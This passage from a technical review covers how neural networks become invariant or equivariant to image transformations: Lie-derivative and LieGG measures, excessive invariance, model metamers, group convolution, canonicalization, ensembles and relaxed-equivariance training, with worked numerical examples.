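The two versions differ only in the transformation. A sensitivity of 0 means complete invariance, and a sensitivity of 1 means the network's representations of the two versions differ as much as those of unrelated images. Speicher and colleagues pasted photographs of objects onto landscapes and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of 18 transformations, such as rotation, blur and a change of hue. The table compares these networks with ones trained on untransformed objects.

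| Test images | Sensitivity after training with the transformation | Sensitivity after training without any |
|---|---|---|
| Same objects as in training | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The invariance carried over almost completely to new objects. On photographs and random patterns, the trained networks' advantage shrank from 0.25 to 0.07 and 0.11, respectively. Speicher and colleagues describe the invariance that carries over as medium to high, which seems too strong for these two cases. They used larger, convolutional networks and measured internal activity instead of probabilities, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. In both, measuring invariance on familiar images overestimated the invariance on very different ones.

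### The derivative along a transformation

All the measures so far compare an image with a copy some distance away. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use the rate at which the output starts to change. If x(t) is the image after a rotation or shift by the amount t, and the output should be invariant, the Lie derivative is

Lf(x) = d/dt f(x(t)) at t = 0

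This is the derivative that tangent propagation penalises during training. If the output should be equivariant, one first undoes the matching change in the output, so that only the violation remains. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. If the derivative were zero for every input, the function would also be invariant to large rotations, since a large rotation consists of many small ones. Measurements on a sample of images cannot establish that the derivative is zero for every input, and they cover only small changes to those images.

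The advantage of measuring the error with a derivative is that the chain rule splits the whole network's error into a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the layer's own error multiplied by the amount that later layers amplify or weaken it. Gruver and colleagues used this sum to locate the layers where networks lose their equivariance to shifts. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that reduce the resolution and from the nonlinear functions applied to each value. In transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches.

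The common cause is aliasing, which happens when a grid is too coarse for the waves on it. If a wave with 9 cycles across an image is sampled at 12 points, the samples are identical to those of a wave with 3 cycles. Shifting the original wave right by 1/36 of the width, a quarter of its cycle, moves the sampled wave left by a quarter of its own cycle, which is 1/12 of the width. Later layers therefore receive a pattern that has moved three times as far as the image, in the opposite direction. Nonlinear functions also cause aliasing by creating frequencies too high for the grid to represent. Tests that shift an image by whole pixels miss this effect.

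Gruver and colleagues measured 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate networks had lower equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shearing. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than transformers, although equivariance to shifts is the usual argument for convolution. Adding an anti-aliasing filter to a ResNet-50 reduced its equivariance error, but larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more. The accurate networks differed from the others in all these respects, so the correlation does not show that equivariance made them accurate.

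The error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images unlike anything in the training data. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapted the measure to networks that must work at any sampling frequency.

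### Recovering a symmetry from a trained network

To use any of these measures, an experimenter has to name the transformation first. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, turn the problem around and calculate which transformations a trained network is invariant to. They describe a gradual transformation by a matrix H, its generator, which moves an input x to approximately x + tHx for a small t. The output F then changes at the rate

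Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Hᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all i and j

The gradient and the input are known, so setting this rate to zero gives one linear equation in the entries of H for each input in the dataset.

A circle shows how it works. Suppose a network has learned F(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is zero on the circle of radius 1. Apart from a factor of 2, each data point gives the equation

H₁₁x₁² + (H₁₂ + H₂₁)x₁x₂ + H₂₂x₂² = 0

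The point (1, 0) requires H₁₁ = 0, and (0, 1) requires H₂₂ = 0. Any other point on the circle then requires H₁₂ = −H₂₁. With H₂₁ = 1, a small step moves (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − tx₂, x₂ + tx₁). This is a rotation, so the calculation finds the circle's symmetry without assuming rotations in advance.

A real network satisfies the equations only approximately, so LieGG finds the H of fixed size that comes closest. The remaining average squared rate of change is the symmetry variance, which is zero for perfect invariance. If the experimenter knows the true symmetry, the distance between its generator and H is the symmetry bias. For images, the method uses only 2-by-2 matrices acting on the pixel coordinates, which cover rotation, scaling, stretching and shearing, but not shifts. Like tangent propagation, LieGG also misses symmetries such as mirroring.

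On randomly rotated digits, LieGG recovered a generator close to rotation from both a two-layer network and a six-layer network with four times as many weights. The generator from the smaller network also contained some scaling and shearing, and neither network was fully invariant. Moskalev and colleagues then varied depth and size separately. More weights reduced both the symmetry variance and the bias, and for a given number of weights, deeper networks were usually more invariant. The correlation between symmetry variance and accuracy was −0.49, so networks with similar accuracy could differ considerably in their invariance. A weakness of symmetry variance as a measure is that it also falls if a network becomes less sensitive to everything, as in spectral decay. Comparing the best direction with the others would distinguish this general loss of sensitivity from invariance to a particular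 transformation.

### Invariance that comes from the images themselves

Photographs of one class already differ in lighting, colour and position, so a network may become invariant to such changes without augmentation. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, tested this on a ResNet18 and a vision transformer with

invariance = (b − d) / b

A network's invariance to a transformation can be measured as 1 − d/b, where d is the cosine distance between the network's internal activity for an image and for its transformed copy, and b is the typical distance between its activity for two unrelated images. If d is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the invariance is 0.8.

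Training on ImageNet raised invariance to shifts and changes in appearance, such as brightness, even without augmentation. Adding the standard random crops and flips raised invariance to shifts only slightly more. Training lowered invariance to rotation and shearing, presumably because most objects in photographs are upright and their orientation helps to identify them. An untrained ResNet18 was equivariant to shifts, as its architecture suggests, but less invariant to them than an untrained transformer.

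Bouchacourt and colleagues also looked for the transformations that account for differences within a class. They transformed one image of a pair from the same class and checked whether the network's activity for the two became more similar. No single transformation increased similarity across all classes. When they chose the best one for each class, similarity rose by 3.4% on average, and 78% of these transformations changed appearance rather than geometry. For fabrics such as velvet and wool, rotation increased similarity the most. The transformations that made images of a class more alike tended to be those for which training had increased invariance. This is some evidence that invariance follows the variation in the data, but they used a trained ResNet18 to measure that variation, so the measures of variation and invariance are not independent.

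In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023), Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues measured how much the activity of each unit in a convolutional network varies when the input is rotated, scaled or shifted. The pattern of invariance across the network hardly depended on the random starting weights, but it changed with the dataset and the transformation.

### Too much invariance

A network can also be invariant to changes that should alter its answer. Some invariance is unavoidable because a classifier reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image to 1,000 logits, so many images must share the same logits. This is a problem when those images show different objects.

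Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed such images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using an invertible network, which loses no information. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the rest are not used for classification. They took the logits from one photograph and the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. This let them combine almost any image content with any class probabilities. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet18. They also used a gradient search to find similar images for an ordinary ResNet152, with approximately equal logits.

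"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes excessive invariance to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. In one experiment, each training digit had an added pixel whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training data but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel, because it had learned to ignore the digit's shape.

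As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers that the first one ignores, and trained the invertible network to make this second classifier fail. This forces information about the class into the logits. Together with another new loss term, this training cut the invertible network's error without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%, though the network still depended heavily on the pixel.

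Becoming invariant to something can make a network less useful for later tasks. Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network to classify the photographs. They then froze the network and trained a new output layer to identify the objects, which it did correctly only 15% of the time. A network trained on photographs without pasted objects reached 56%, because its training had not made it invariant to them.

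Adversarial training can cause excessive invariance because it assumes that a perturbation below a certain size cannot change what the image shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this assumption fails for handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, so a network that gives the same answer under every 20-pixel change must get one of the two wrong.

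They produced such images by finding a similar digit of another class, aligning it with the original, and copying over parts of the difference. Forty people then labelled the results. When the attack changed a limited number of pixels, an undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the images they assigned to a new class, while five networks designed to resist perturbations agreed on only 27% to 58%. When the attack could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended network agreed on 51% and the others on 8% to 27%.

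Another network was mathematically proven to keep the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on only 12% of 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand within this limit. The proof is valid, but it defines the original label as correct even after the image has become a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one. They tested only digits because no network at the time could resist large perturbations of photographs.

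### Model metamers

Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but produce the same response. The classic example is different mixtures of wavelengths that look like the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for neural networks and asked people what the images showed. To make a metamer, they chose a layer, recorded its activity for a natural image, and adjusted an image of random noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity. Because later layers receive their information from that layer, they respond almost identically too, and the network gives both images the same label.

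If the network's invariances were like people's, people would put the metamer in the same category as the original. They could do this with metamers from early layers. With metamers from the last layers of all ten vision networks tested, people's accuracy in choosing among 16 categories fell almost to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Two speech recognition networks gave a similar result when listeners had to identify a word. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so learning to classify is not its only cause. Changes to training and architecture made some metamers easier to recognise, but none eliminated the difference between the networks' invariances and people's.

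Feather and colleagues also showed one network's metamers to other networks. People and the other networks generally failed to recognise the same metamers, so the excess invariance is largely specific to each network rather than required by the task. However, as with the single-image Fourier masks, the search started from the network and produced images that no camera would. The results show that a network's invariances extend to unrecognisable images, but not how often those invariances cause errors on natural ones.

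Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, measured how well people see changes in a network's features. They altered photographs step by step along features taken from an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50, and adjusted the size of each change according to whether the participant could still see it. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than to changes in late-layer ones. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, whereas Feather and colleagues found the largest differences in late layers. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but that don't register in a network, and these accumulate towards the output. Kamao and colleagues tested for the opposite error, which was more common near the input, where a change registers in the network but people miss it.

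## Building symmetry into the architecture

Augmentation and invariance penalties leave most networks only approximately invariant, and the approximation often gets worse on unfamiliar images. An architecture can make the invariance exact for every input, whatever the weights. Designers can force certain weights to be equal, average a network's outputs over the input's orbit, or turn each input to a standard pose before the network processes it.

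### Convolution as the layer that respects shifts

Consider a linear layer that turns a row of four values into another row of four. The ends of the row are joined, so a value that shifts off the right end reappears on the left. The layer has 16 weights, one for each pair of an output position i and an input position j:

output(i) = Σⱼ W(i, j) x(j)

Suppose that shifting the input by one place must always shift the output by one place. The weight from input 2 to output 1 must then equal the weight from input 3 to output 2, and in general

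W(i + 1, j + 1) = W(i, j)

The weight can therefore depend only on the distance k = j − i, which leaves four free weights, and the layer becomes

output(i) = Σₖ w(k) x(i + k)

This formula slides a single filter w along the row, which machine learning researchers call convolution. For example, a filter that subtracts from each value its right-hand neighbour turns the row 8, 4, 4, 4 into 4, 0, 0, −4. It turns the shifted row 4, 8, 4, 4 into −4, 4, 0, 0, which is the first result shifted by one place.

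Convolution is thus the only kind of linear layer that is equivariant to shifts. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites a proof of the same result for all compact groups, which include every finite group and the rotations by any angle. Most convolutional layers also restrict the filter to a few neighbouring positions, often three by three pixels, though equivariance doesn't require this.

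### Group convolution on a tiny image

Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that detects vertical edges will miss the same edge after a quarter turn. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, solved this by moving the filter with every transformation in a group instead of only with shifts:

output(g) = Σᵧ x(y) ψ(g⁻¹y)

Here y runs over the pixels, ψ is the filter, and g is a shift combined with a quarter turn. The layer rotates the filter to four orientations, slides each version over the image, and keeps four response maps.

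A two-by-two filter with the rows 1 −1 / 1 1 adds three pixels in the shape of an L and subtracts the pixel at the top right. A three-by-three image with the rows 1 0 0 / 1 1 0 / 0 0 0 contains one such L. A quarter turn anticlockwise changes the image to 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 / 1 1 0. The filter fits into each image in four places, so each response map is two by two.

| Anticlockwise rotation of the filter | Responses to the original image | Responses to the turned image |
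|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 1 / 0 1 | 1 1 / 1 2 |
| 90° | 1 1 / 0 −1 | 1 1 / 3 0 |
| 180° | 1 −1 / 2 1 | 1 −1 / 1 0 |
| 270° | 1 1 / 2 1 | −1 1 / 1 2 |
| Largest of the four | 3 1 / 2 1 | 1 1 / 3 2 |

When the image turns, each map makes a quarter turn and moves down one row of the table, except the 270° map, which turns and moves to the top. For example, the map 3 1 / 0 1 reappears as 1 1 / 3 0 in the 90° row. Taking the largest of the four responses at each position gives a single map that turns with the image. The largest value in that map is 3 for both images, so this number is invariant.

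From the second layer on, the input has four maps per feature, so each filter needs a separate set of weights for each orientation. Rotating the filter turns every set and moves it to the next orientation, as the maps moved in the table. The network can then recognise a combination of parts by their relative orientation, whichever way the whole combination is turned. Applying the same nonlinear function to every value preserves the equivariance, so designers can stack any number of these layers.

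Cohen and Welling tested this on handwritten digits rotated by random angles, with 10,000 training images. An ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. A network with group convolutions and about the same number of weights misclassified 2.28%. A third network took the largest response over the four orientations after every layer. It was also invariant, but it misclassified 3.21%, probably because it lost the relative orientation of the parts of a digit.

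The possible confusion between 6 and 9, mentioned earlier, mattered little here. If the two digits had been indistinguishable, guessing between them would have caused errors on about 10% of all images. Handwritten sixes and nines evidently differ in more than orientation.

Group convolution also helped on CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. Building quarter turns and reflections into the convolutions of a 44-layer network reduced its error from 9.45% to 6.46% without data augmentation, and from 5.61% to 4.94% when training images were augmented with small shifts and horizontal flips. One likely reason is that edges and textures appear in many orientations even when whole objects do not.

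The guarantee has practical limits. If a layer keeps only every second position, it remains equivariant to shifts by two pixels but not by one. Quarter turns map the pixel grid exactly onto itself, but a 45-degree turn requires interpolation between pixels, which introduces small errors. Cohen and Welling's construction lists every transformation separately, so it can't cover all rotation angles or very large groups.

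The symmetry of the final output is a separate choice. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) describes a network for microscope images of tissue that pools over orientations only in its last layer. This pooling can make the output invariant when the task is classification, but when the task is to mark regions of tissue, the output has to rotate with the image.

### Averaging outputs and standard poses

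Orbit averaging, introduced earlier for quarter turns, needs no special layers. For an equivariant result, each output has to be turned back before averaging:

F(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx)

The compute needed grows with the size of the group, because each prediction requires one run per transformation. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) reduces the number of runs by averaging over a suitable subset of the transformations.

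Using a standard pose, also called canonicalization, requires only one run of the main network. A function c estimates the pose of the input, the network f processes the input after turning it to the standard pose, and the result is turned back:

F(x) = c(x) f(c(x)⁻¹x)

F is equivariant if c is. An invariant classifier doesn't need the last step. In the tiny image above, exactly one corner pixel is lit, so c could be the turn that takes the version lit at the top left to the given image. Undoing that turn makes all four rotated versions identical before they reach f.

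The rule fails for an image with no lit corner or several equally bright ones. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) notes that no equivariant c can exist for inputs that are themselves symmetric, because c would have to give two answers for the same image. This is harmless for an invariant classifier, since all the tied poses look the same. Near ties are more troublesome because if two corners have brightnesses of 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny change can reverse their order and give f an image turned by 90 degrees, so the output may change abruptly.

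*Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes two ways to learn c that Kaba and colleagues proposed. One is to train a small equivariant network that outputs a transformation. The other is to learn a score and choose the transformation that minimises it.

The main advantage is that f can be any existing network. *CP²* (2025) emphasises that this lets ordinary pretrained predictors work inside an equivariant system. *SAVLA* (2026), which studies robots controlled by vision-language models, notes that redesigning every layer of a pretrained model with billions of weights is impractical, but that errors in an estimated pose carry over directly to the prediction.

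### What averaging gains

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated how much orbit averaging improves a model. They assume that transformed inputs are as likely as the originals. Any function f then splits into two parts,

f = f̄ + f⊥

where f̄ is the average of f over the orbit and f⊥ is the remainder, which averages to zero over every orbit. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that the average of their product over the data is zero. Averaging therefore projects f onto the set of invariant functions, much as a vertical light projects a point onto the floor. Of all invariant functions, f̄ is the closest to f in mean squared distance.

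If the correct answer is itself invariant, apart from random noise, the orthogonality gives an exact result for squared error:

error of f − error of f̄ = average of ‖f⊥(x)‖²

Suppose x₁ and x₂ take the values 1 and −1 in all four combinations, the correct output is x₁, and a trained model computes 0.9x₁ + 0.3x₂. Averaging over flips of the sign of x₂ leaves 0.9x₁. The mean squared error falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the difference, 0.09, is the mean square of the discarded term, 0.3x₂. Under these assumptions, measuring how much a model's outputs vary over an orbit gives the exact error caused by the missing symmetry. If the correct output depended on the sign of x₂, averaging could increase the error.

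Elesedy and Zaidi also calculated the expected gain for linear regression with d normally distributed inputs and n training examples. When n is larger than d + 1, it is

gain = σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels, and dim A is the number of independent directions in weight space that averaging removes. If the output must not depend on the order of the inputs, all the weights must be equal, so dim A is d − 1. If only the sign of one input is irrelevant, dim A is 1. The table gives the gain for ten inputs and a noise variance of 1.

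| Symmetry | Directions removed | Gain with 31 examples | Gain with 111 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any order of the inputs | 9 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Sign of one input | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Built-in symmetry helps most when the group is large relative to the problem and data are scarce. With enough examples, the ordinary model learns to ignore the irrelevant directions. The formula applies only to linear models, but the projection result applies to any function, including a neural network. It also explains why the common practice of averaging predictions over transformed copies of an input at test time reduces squared error when the task has the symmetry.

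### When augmented training gives the same function

Training a network on transformed copies of its data does not usually make it equivalent to a network with the symmetry built in. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a case in which an orbit-averaged network reached a target accuracy that a network trained with augmentation did not. Averaging the second network's outputs over transformed inputs at test time closed the gap, because the two procedures then amounted to the same model. This equivalence does not extend to group convolutions, whose inner layers are also equivariant.

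Averaging over networks instead of inputs can also produce exact symmetry. An ensemble averages the outputs of many networks trained from different random weights. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that an infinitely large ensemble of infinitely wide networks is equivariant if its members train on every transformed copy of the data. This holds at every stage of training, and for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

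The loss (w² − 1)², used earlier to illustrate drift, shows how this can happen. Let each network compute wx₂, and let w start with a random sign. Half of the networks end at w = 1 and half at w = −1. Each network's output changes when the sign of x₂ flips, but the average output is zero throughout training and therefore invariant.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) drops the infinite-width requirement and allows random augmentation. It assumes that transformed versions of the starting weights are equally likely, and that the architecture can represent them all. Square filters satisfy the second condition for quarter turns, but a filter that covers only a pixel and its right-hand neighbour does not, because the rotated filter would need a pixel above or below.

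The symmetry is exact only for the average over infinitely many ensemble members. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves a related result for networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. Under certain conditions, if the distribution starts out symmetric, the network's prediction remains equivariant throughout training on augmented data.

Gerken and Kessel tested finite ensembles on a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, whose energy does not change when the grid is rotated. On inputs unlike the training data, single networks' predictions varied across the four orientations by about 82% of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by 0.8%.

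They also trained classifiers on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. For each digit, they counted how many of its rotated versions received the same label as the upright one, which was included in the count.

| Method | Out of 4 rotations | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
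| Built-in equivariance | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Standard pose | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

For quarter turns, only the equivariant network and the standard-pose method were perfect. For finer rotations, interpolation errors reduced their advantage, and the ensemble did as well as the equivariant network.

In *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024) proved that when networks are very wide, group-convolutional ones and ordinary ones trained with augmentation have the same expected prediction at every stage of training.

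The equality concerns averages, which matters for finding out what a network depends on. Each network in an augmented ensemble may use an image's orientation, with the differences cancelling out in the average, whereas a network with built-in invariance cannot use it.

### Features that come in families

If a classifier's architecture makes it exactly invariant to rotation, we know before training that it cannot use the orientation of the whole image, without having to search over masks or transformations. It can still use the angle between two parts of the image, since rotating the whole image doesn't change that angle. We also cannot infer from the invariance which of the remaining cues the network uses.

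Features in an equivariant network come in families whose members differ only by a transformation in the group, so anyone who understands one member understands the rest. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found similar families in InceptionV1, an ordinary convolutional network trained on ImageNet. One family has ten units that detect curves in different orientations. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector's response faded as the next one's grew. They also found families whose members differ in size, colour, or left-right direction, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right.

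The weights between these units had a matching pattern. If T is a rotation that turns unit a into T(a) and unit b into T(b), then approximately

weight(a → b) = weight(T(a) → T(b))

A group convolution enforces this equality. For example, each curve detector received positive weights from earlier detectors for the same orientation and negative weights from those for the opposite orientation, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotated with the curve.

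Olah and colleagues then trained a network in which half of the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. The network developed counterparts to several of InceptionV1's families, including detectors for curves, boundaries and the direction of fur. They present this as a successful prediction, although the network's accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it. They chose some of their examples for clarity and warn that natural families can have missing members or units with slightly different connections. Treating such a family as perfectly equivariant would hide those exceptions.

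Finding families by hand is slow. A common tool for finding features automatically is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activity ψ(x) as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

ψ(x) ≈ Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ

Dᵢ is the pattern of activity that represents feature i, and zᵢ(x) is the feature's strength for input x, which is zero for most features. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, adapted this method to InceptionV1. Her version takes the activity for an unaltered image and predicts the activity for 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations with and without a reflection. Each feature has 32 patterns, and comparing them reveals its symmetry. The patterns for a line detector matched after half a turn, while those for a curve detector matched only after a full turn. The features also formed clearer groups than those from a standard sparse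 autoencoder, though Gorton judged this from a map of the features and examined only one layer.

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, started from a weakness of standard autoencoders. If a network's activity changes when an object turns, the autoencoder may need a separate feature for the object in each orientation. They trained theirs to give the same strengths zᵢ for every rotated version of an image and to reconstruct the activity for the unrotated one. Separately, they learned a matrix M that predicts the effect of a quarter turn on the activity:

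ψ(gx) ≈ Mψ(x) ≈ Σ zᵢ(x)MDᵢ

Applying M twice predicts the effect of a half turn. The table gives R² for M and for the assumption that turning the image changes nothing. R² is the share of the variation in the activity that a prediction explains.

| Network and images | With M | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, simple shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 |
| Fully connected network, simple shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 |
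| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 |

None of these networks had rotation built in, yet a single matrix described most of the effect of a rotation. In the last three rows, though, much of the agreement comes from activity that the rotation barely changed.

To test whether the features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic trained simple classifiers on them, for example to identify four kinds of galaxy or 18 types of blood cell. The equivariant autoencoders gave better results than the standard ones, even though they usually reconstructed the activity for these images less accurately. On artificial data with known features, the equivariant autoencoders also found the features more reliably but reconstructed the data less accurately when there were more features than dimensions.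 A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

The galaxy and blood cell tests somewhat favour the equivariant autoencoders, because orientation is irrelevant to those labels. In some of the tests on simple shapes, the labels did depend on orientation. The strengths zᵢ do not encode how far an image has turned, so reconstructing it in the right orientation requires information from another source. If the classifiers received such reconstructions, this extra information could explain part of their advantage on those tests. The training objective makes zᵢ invariant, so its invariance is not evidence that the network itself ignores orientation.

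### Small filters and high frequencies

A built-in symmetry can affect dependence in ways unrelated to the transformation it covers. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels*, tested whether convolution with small filters makes networks rely more on high frequencies. They compared three main types of network:

| Network | Same filter at every position | Small filters |
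|---|---|---|
| Full-kernel convolution | Yes | No, as large as the image |
| Local convolution | Yes | Yes |
| Locally connected | No | Yes |

They trained these networks on five sets of small images. They then calculated the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies, for each network's overall weighting of the pixels and for the adversarial perturbation that changed its answer. For nonlinear networks, they approximated the weighting by the gradient. Local convolution generally gave higher frequencies than the other two designs on both measures. The exceptions were handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which contain less useful high-frequency detail. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the share of the weights' energy at high frequencies fell as the filters grew from 3 pixels wide to the full 32, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

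The uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis explains the effect of filter size, because it requires a pattern confined to a small region to spread over many frequencies. In the four-sample row, a filter with only one nonzero weight responds equally to the average, the slow wave and the fast wave. The filter (½, ½), which averages two neighbours, removes the fast wave but passes about 71% of the slow one. A filter that passes only the average must cover all four samples, as (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) does.

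Small filters therefore cannot restrict a layer to a narrow band of low frequencies. Caro and colleagues prove that, in linear convolutional networks, making the filters smaller concentrates more of the overall weights' energy at high frequencies. The uncertainty principle alone implies only a wider spread across frequencies, which would also add low frequencies to a filter tuned to high ones. But most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, so a wider spread mainly means more sensitivity to high ones. Locally connected networks have equally small filters, so filter size doesn't explain how they differ from local convolution. This difference suggests that sharing the filter across positions also contributes.

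In another experiment, Caro and colleagues added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. The pattern identified the image's class and contained only low, medium or high frequencies. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks, which could reach 100% by using the pattern.

| Network and depth | No pattern | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-kernel convolution, 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
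| Full-kernel convolution, 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected, 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected, 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Local convolution, 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Local convolution, 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

All the networks learned the low-frequency pattern, but only the deeper local convolution learned the others almost completely. The architecture strongly affected which of the available cues the network learned to use. Caro and colleagues also take this as evidence about nonlinear networks, which is less convincing because the networks in the table are linear.

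Their evidence from ImageNet is broader but less controlled. Adversarial perturbations for convolutional networks had more of their energy at high frequencies than those for vision transformers, and networks that combine the two designs were in between. Among the transformers, those that divide the image into larger patches had lower-frequency perturbations, as expected from the argument about filter size. They tested existing networks, so differences in training may have contributed to these results.

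Modas's frequency-swapping experiments, by contrast, suggested that a network's frequency dependence comes mainly from its training data. The two results are compatible. Modas varied the images, while Caro and colleagues kept the images the same and varied the architecture. They found that local convolution increased reliance on high frequencies mainly when the images had useful information at those frequencies.

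## Penalties of adjustable strength and symmetries learned from data

Many tasks are only approximately symmetric. The laws of motion are the same in all directions, but gravity makes the vertical direction special for a walking person. A network with full rotational symmetry built in cannot use this difference, while an unconstrained network has to learn everything about rotation from examples. Some training methods and layers fall between these extremes and let the experimenter adjust the degree of symmetry. If the symmetry is unknown, the experimenter can try to learn it from the data, together with the network's weights.

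### A weighted loss on transformed copies

Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, trained unconstrained networks with a loss that has two adjustable weights. Their method, REMUL, minimises

α·L(f(x), y) + β·L(f(gx), g′y)

Here g is a random rotation, redrawn at every training step, and g′ is the matching change to the correct answer. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary augmentation and setting β = 0 gives training without augmentation, so REMUL mixes the two in adjustable proportions. Elhag and colleagues call the second term an equivariance loss, but it compares the network's output with the transformed answer, not with the network's output for the unrotated input.

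In the earlier two-input model, this has the same effect as scrambling x₂ in a fraction β/(α + β) of the training examples, so when α = β the model uses x₂ half as much.

Elhag and colleagues measured equivariance by averaging g′f(x) and f(gx) over 100 random rotations and taking the distance between the two averages. This measure can miss violations that cancel out. For example, a function that doubles the angle of a point in the plane is not equivariant to rotation, but both averages are zero. They also compared the outputs for each rotation before averaging, which avoids this problem. The two measures behaved similarly in their experiments.

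A larger β made a transformer both more equivariant and more accurate on simulated particles that attract one another, where the symmetry is exact. An intermediate β was best on recordings of people walking. With 200 training examples of walking, the mean squared error was 0.0495 for REMUL, 0.0521 for ordinary training and 0.0530 for augmentation. Two transformers with built-in symmetry had errors of 0.1085 and 0.1006, but they treated every direction in space alike, which is the wrong symmetry for walking. A fairer comparison would use a network with symmetry only around the vertical axis, or one that receives the direction of gravity as an input.

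Elhag and colleagues also predicted the motion of eight small molecules. A graph network trained with REMUL had a lower error than its equivariant counterpart on six of them. Even without any symmetry training, the same graph network had a lower error than the equivariant one on four, including aspirin (9.26 against 14.41), for which adding REMUL hardly changed the error. They suggest that full equivariance is unsuitable for aspirin because of its asymmetric shape. This is doubtful, because the forces within a molecule turn with it whatever its shape. The training and test examples may instead have had similar orientations, which would help an unconstrained network.

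REMUL's practical advantage is speed. One of the equivariant transformers took about ten times as long to make predictions as an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, and about 2.5 times as long to train as one with REMUL.

### Penalising the asymmetric part of each layer

REMUL samples one transformation at a time. Berndt and Stühmer (2026), in *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-Based Regularisation*, instead penalise the weights directly, for all transformations in the group at once. For a linear layer with the weight matrix W, they calculate

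P(W) = average over g of g′⁻¹Wg

This is the closest equivariant layer to W, by the same projection argument that Elesedy and Zaidi used for whole functions. The penalty is

λ‖W − P(W)‖²

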